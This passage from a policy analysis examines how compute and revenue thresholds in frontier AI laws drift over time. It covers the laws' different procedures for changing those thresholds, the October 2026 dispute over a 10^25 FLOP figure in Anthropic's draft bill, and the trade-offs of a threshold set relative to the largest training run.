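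These totals forecast the number of models worldwide, not the number of companies a law will cover, and one developer may have ten models. Epoch AI leaves out unannounced models, and it counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one because R1 is a further-trained version of V3. A law that required a report on each version would produce more reports than the forecast suggests. Even the count of existing models is partly guesswork, because when developers disclose too little, Epoch AI looks for models that score as well on benchmarks as others known to have passed 10^25, and then estimates their compute.

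To see why the count rises, suppose four developers each train one large model a year, and each developer's runs grow 4.6-fold annually.

| Developer | This year (FLOP) | Next year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10^27 | 4.6 × 10^27 | 2.1 × 10^28 |
| B | 2 × 10^26 | 9.2 × 10^26 | 4.2 × 10^27 |
| C | 4 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^26 | 8.5 × 10^26 |
| D | 5 × 10^24 | 2.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| **Developers above 10^26** | 2 | 3 | 4 |

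Developer D's model is never more than 0.5% of the size of Developer A's, but within two years both D and A are frontier developers under the law.

Inflation also lowers the $500 million revenue threshold in real terms. If prices rise by 3% a year, $500 million in ten years will buy what about $372 million buys today. A company with $400 million in sales would pass the threshold in the eighth year if its sales only kept pace with prices. Real growth can bring a company over the threshold much faster. A developer with $60 million in sales that triples them every year passes $500 million in two years. That is less of a flaw, because the developer can afford more by then, whereas a company brought in by inflation is no richer. Indexing the threshold to prices would solve the inflation problem, but the state definitions use a fixed dollar amount.

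### Raising the threshold or lowering it

The best argument for raising a compute threshold is that regulators have limited time and should spend it where new dangers are likely to appear first. If the median forecast is right, an office that had to review 30 models in 2027 would have to review almost eight times as many by 2030, most of them well behind the leaders. The Center for Data Innovation calls the burden on their developers a "compliance tax" and says that covering so many models blurs the distinction the law was meant to draw. A model that is only as capable as those anyone can already download also gives an attacker little extra help, and defenders have had some time to prepare for it.

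The argument for lowering the threshold is that a cyberattack that does $1 billion in damage is just as bad if the model behind it ranks fiftieth in the world. As methods improve, developers need less compute to reach a given ability, each year about a sixth of what they needed the year before, on Ho and colleagues' rough estimate. More developers can then afford to build a model with that ability, including some with weak safeguards or none, and more of these models fall below a threshold that stays at 10^26.

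Which argument is stronger depends partly on how fast society can adapt. Companies can often fix a software flaw within weeks of learning about it, so a hacking skill may lose some of its value to attackers before it reaches cheaper models. Biological defences are slower. Anthropic (2026) points out in its June policy framework that disease surveillance and stockpiles take years to build. A few months' warning from the frontier helps much less there, so the case for a lower threshold is stronger for biological risks than for most cyber risks.

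The two arguments also soon require different thresholds, so no single number could serve both purposes for long. If 10^26 is the right figure for both today, then in two years the threshold would have to rise to 2.1 × 10^27 to keep its place relative to the largest run, but fall to about 2.8 × 10^24 to keep covering the same abilities. Those figures differ by a factor of roughly 760.

### Who holds the power

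| Law or proposal | Who can change the number | Direction | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The legislature, advised by the Department of Technology | Either | Yearly |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Either | When necessary |
| FRONTIER Act, July version (unpassed) | An under secretary of commerce | Compute, revenue and spending thresholds can only rise | At least every two years |
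| Center for Data Innovation's proposal | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Either | Regular |

In **California**, the legislature decides whether to change the threshold. The Department of Technology's first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, and are nonbinding. If the legislature acted on them during 2027, the change would ordinarily take effect in January 2028, and the largest training runs could be 4.6 times as big by then. New York and Illinois wrote the same number into their own statutes, so a change in California would end the uniformity that New York's governor negotiated for in March.

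The EU's procedure is quicker. Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when technological developments make this necessary. Parliament and the Council of member states have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. The article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. Better algorithms let developers reach dangerous capabilities with less compute, which favours a lower threshold, while better hardware makes every training run bigger, which favours a higher one. The article's stated aim is for the threshold to reflect the state of the art, which seems to favour raising it. By late July 2026 the Commission had not used this power to change the figure. It has less need to hurry than California does, because it can already designate a dangerous model below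 the threshold.

#### A threshold that can only rise

The July version of the FRONTIER Act, as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, lets a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but gives no power to lower them. The under secretary must decide at least once every two years whether an increase is warranted and publish the reasons.

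There is a reasonable argument for letting an agency raise a threshold but not lower it. Congress would then decide the widest group of companies the law could cover. A start-up below the threshold would know that no official could lower the threshold to bring it in, and companies worried about regulators expanding their own reach would have less reason to oppose the bill.

However, the rule conflicts with the bill's own criteria. The under secretary must set each threshold at the level best suited to covering the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and excluding the rest, taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. If those advances made models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations dangerous, the under secretary would need to lower the threshold to meet the criteria, but the bill would forbid it. A mistaken increase would also be permanent unless Congress reversed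 it. If the under secretary raised the compute threshold to 10^27 and a dangerous model then appeared at 4 × 10^26, the agency could not return to the original figure.

Under the bill, a change could take effect no sooner than 180 days after final publication. Delays like this usually give companies time to prepare for new duties, but every change would remove duties, so the delay would only make harmless developers wait longer for relief.

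#### A definition kept by a testing centre

Of the four designs, only the capability-based definition that the Center for Data Innovation wants from CAISI could respond to both pressures at once. CAISI could exclude an old model that no longer adds to the danger and include a small one that does, without having to find a single number that works for both.

The main drawback is uncertainty for developers, who can't run a capability test on a model they have not trained and so would not know at the start of a run whether the law applied. An update could also change the status of models already on sale. CAISI would need to publish its tests and give notice of changes, yet some tests for weapons knowledge have to stay secret. The proposal also has CAISI consult the private sector, but the companies that know most about the tests are the ones the definition would bind, and each would have an interest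 in wording that covers its rivals.

### The October 2026 dispute over 10^25

The choice of number became a political fight in the autumn of 2026. On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The next day David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, asked in a post whether 10^25 operations was still the frontier. He said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*).

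Sacks returned to the subject on November 30, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlined principles for federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that Sacks argued leading models now use about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed figure. He said large laboratories could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones, so the rule might strengthen the companies already ahead.

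Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft translates the company's June framework into legislative language. His statement, quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), deals with state law, the power to block models, and how much harm must be at stake. The framework answers Sacks better, because 10^25 is only half of its test. A developer must also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

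Sacks is right if the compute figure is considered alone. At the 2024 price used earlier, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million, which many start-ups can raise. But a start-up with $30 million in sales and an $80 million research budget would be far below both of the framework's financial thresholds. If the draft bill keeps those thresholds, it would reach very few companies that most people would call start-ups. The word "eventually" makes his claim more plausible, because AI companies' sales and budgets are growing and the framework does not index its $1 billion spending figure. But "most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration, because most technology companies build on other firms' models and never train one this large. His objection fits the EU's law better, whose 10^25 presumption has no financial test.

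The framework's test would also correct some of the errors in the last section's comparison. It would cover the open-weight developer, which trained its model with 5 × 10^25 operations, if more than $500 million of its $700 million in revenue comes from AI. It would not cover the conglomerate, whose $40 billion in revenue comes from other business. It would cover the laboratory without revenue, which spent $2 billion over three years, only if the laboratory spent more than $1 billion of that in a single year.

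Safety advocates, on the other side of the debate, also criticized the draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it "remarkably rigid", because the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, leaving only Congress able to strengthen the rules. This fits poorly with the June framework, which would have an agency review who is covered at least once a year and suggests that a capability threshold may make sense as dangerous models take less compute to train. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the draft's wording on state law. Cimino also said that the draft did not include everything the company wanted enacted.

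### A threshold that follows the largest run

A legislature could avoid the drift by writing a proportion into the law instead of a fixed number. The law might cover any model trained with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest known run. In the four-developer example, it would cover A and B every year and never C or D, because each keeps the same position relative to A. Epoch AI's median scenario has 11 notable models above that line in 2030, few enough for a small office to manage.

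A threshold set as a share of the largest training run requires somebody to know how large that run was. Only its developer has the exact figure, and developers often treat it as a trade secret. Developer B would have to estimate a rival's training compute to find out whether the law applied to its own model. If that estimate were wrong by a factor of two, B's figure for the threshold would be wrong by the same factor. Whether the law applied could also change during a run. B might start training at 20% of the record and finish at 4% because A had released a model trained with more compute in the meantime.

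A government agency could solve most of this by collecting the figures in confidence and announcing a fixed threshold for the following year. The Commission is well placed to do this because developers that notify it of a model above 10^25 must state the training compute to two significant digits. It would still miss runs that developers never intend for the European market. The three state laws require no such figure, so an American agency would first need a new reporting requirement. Publishing a threshold set at a tenth of the leader's compute would also reveal the confidential figure, since a threshold of 1.2 × 10^26 would mean that the leader had used 1.2 × 10^27. Basing the threshold on the average of the five largest runs, and rounding it, would hide individual figures and make it harder for one company to raise the threshold for everyone by exaggerating its compute.

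None of this solves the more serious problem that a relative threshold measures a developer's rank. Suppose developer C trains a model with 1.8 × 10^26 operations next year. If methods improve sixfold by then, that model will be about as capable as one trained with 1.1 × 10^27 operations today, slightly more than A is using now. The fixed American threshold would cover C's model, but the relative one would exempt it because its training would use only 4% as much compute as that of A's new model. A legislature could prevent this by capping the relative threshold at, for example, 10^26, but in this example the cap would apply from the first year, so the threshold would again be a fixed number.
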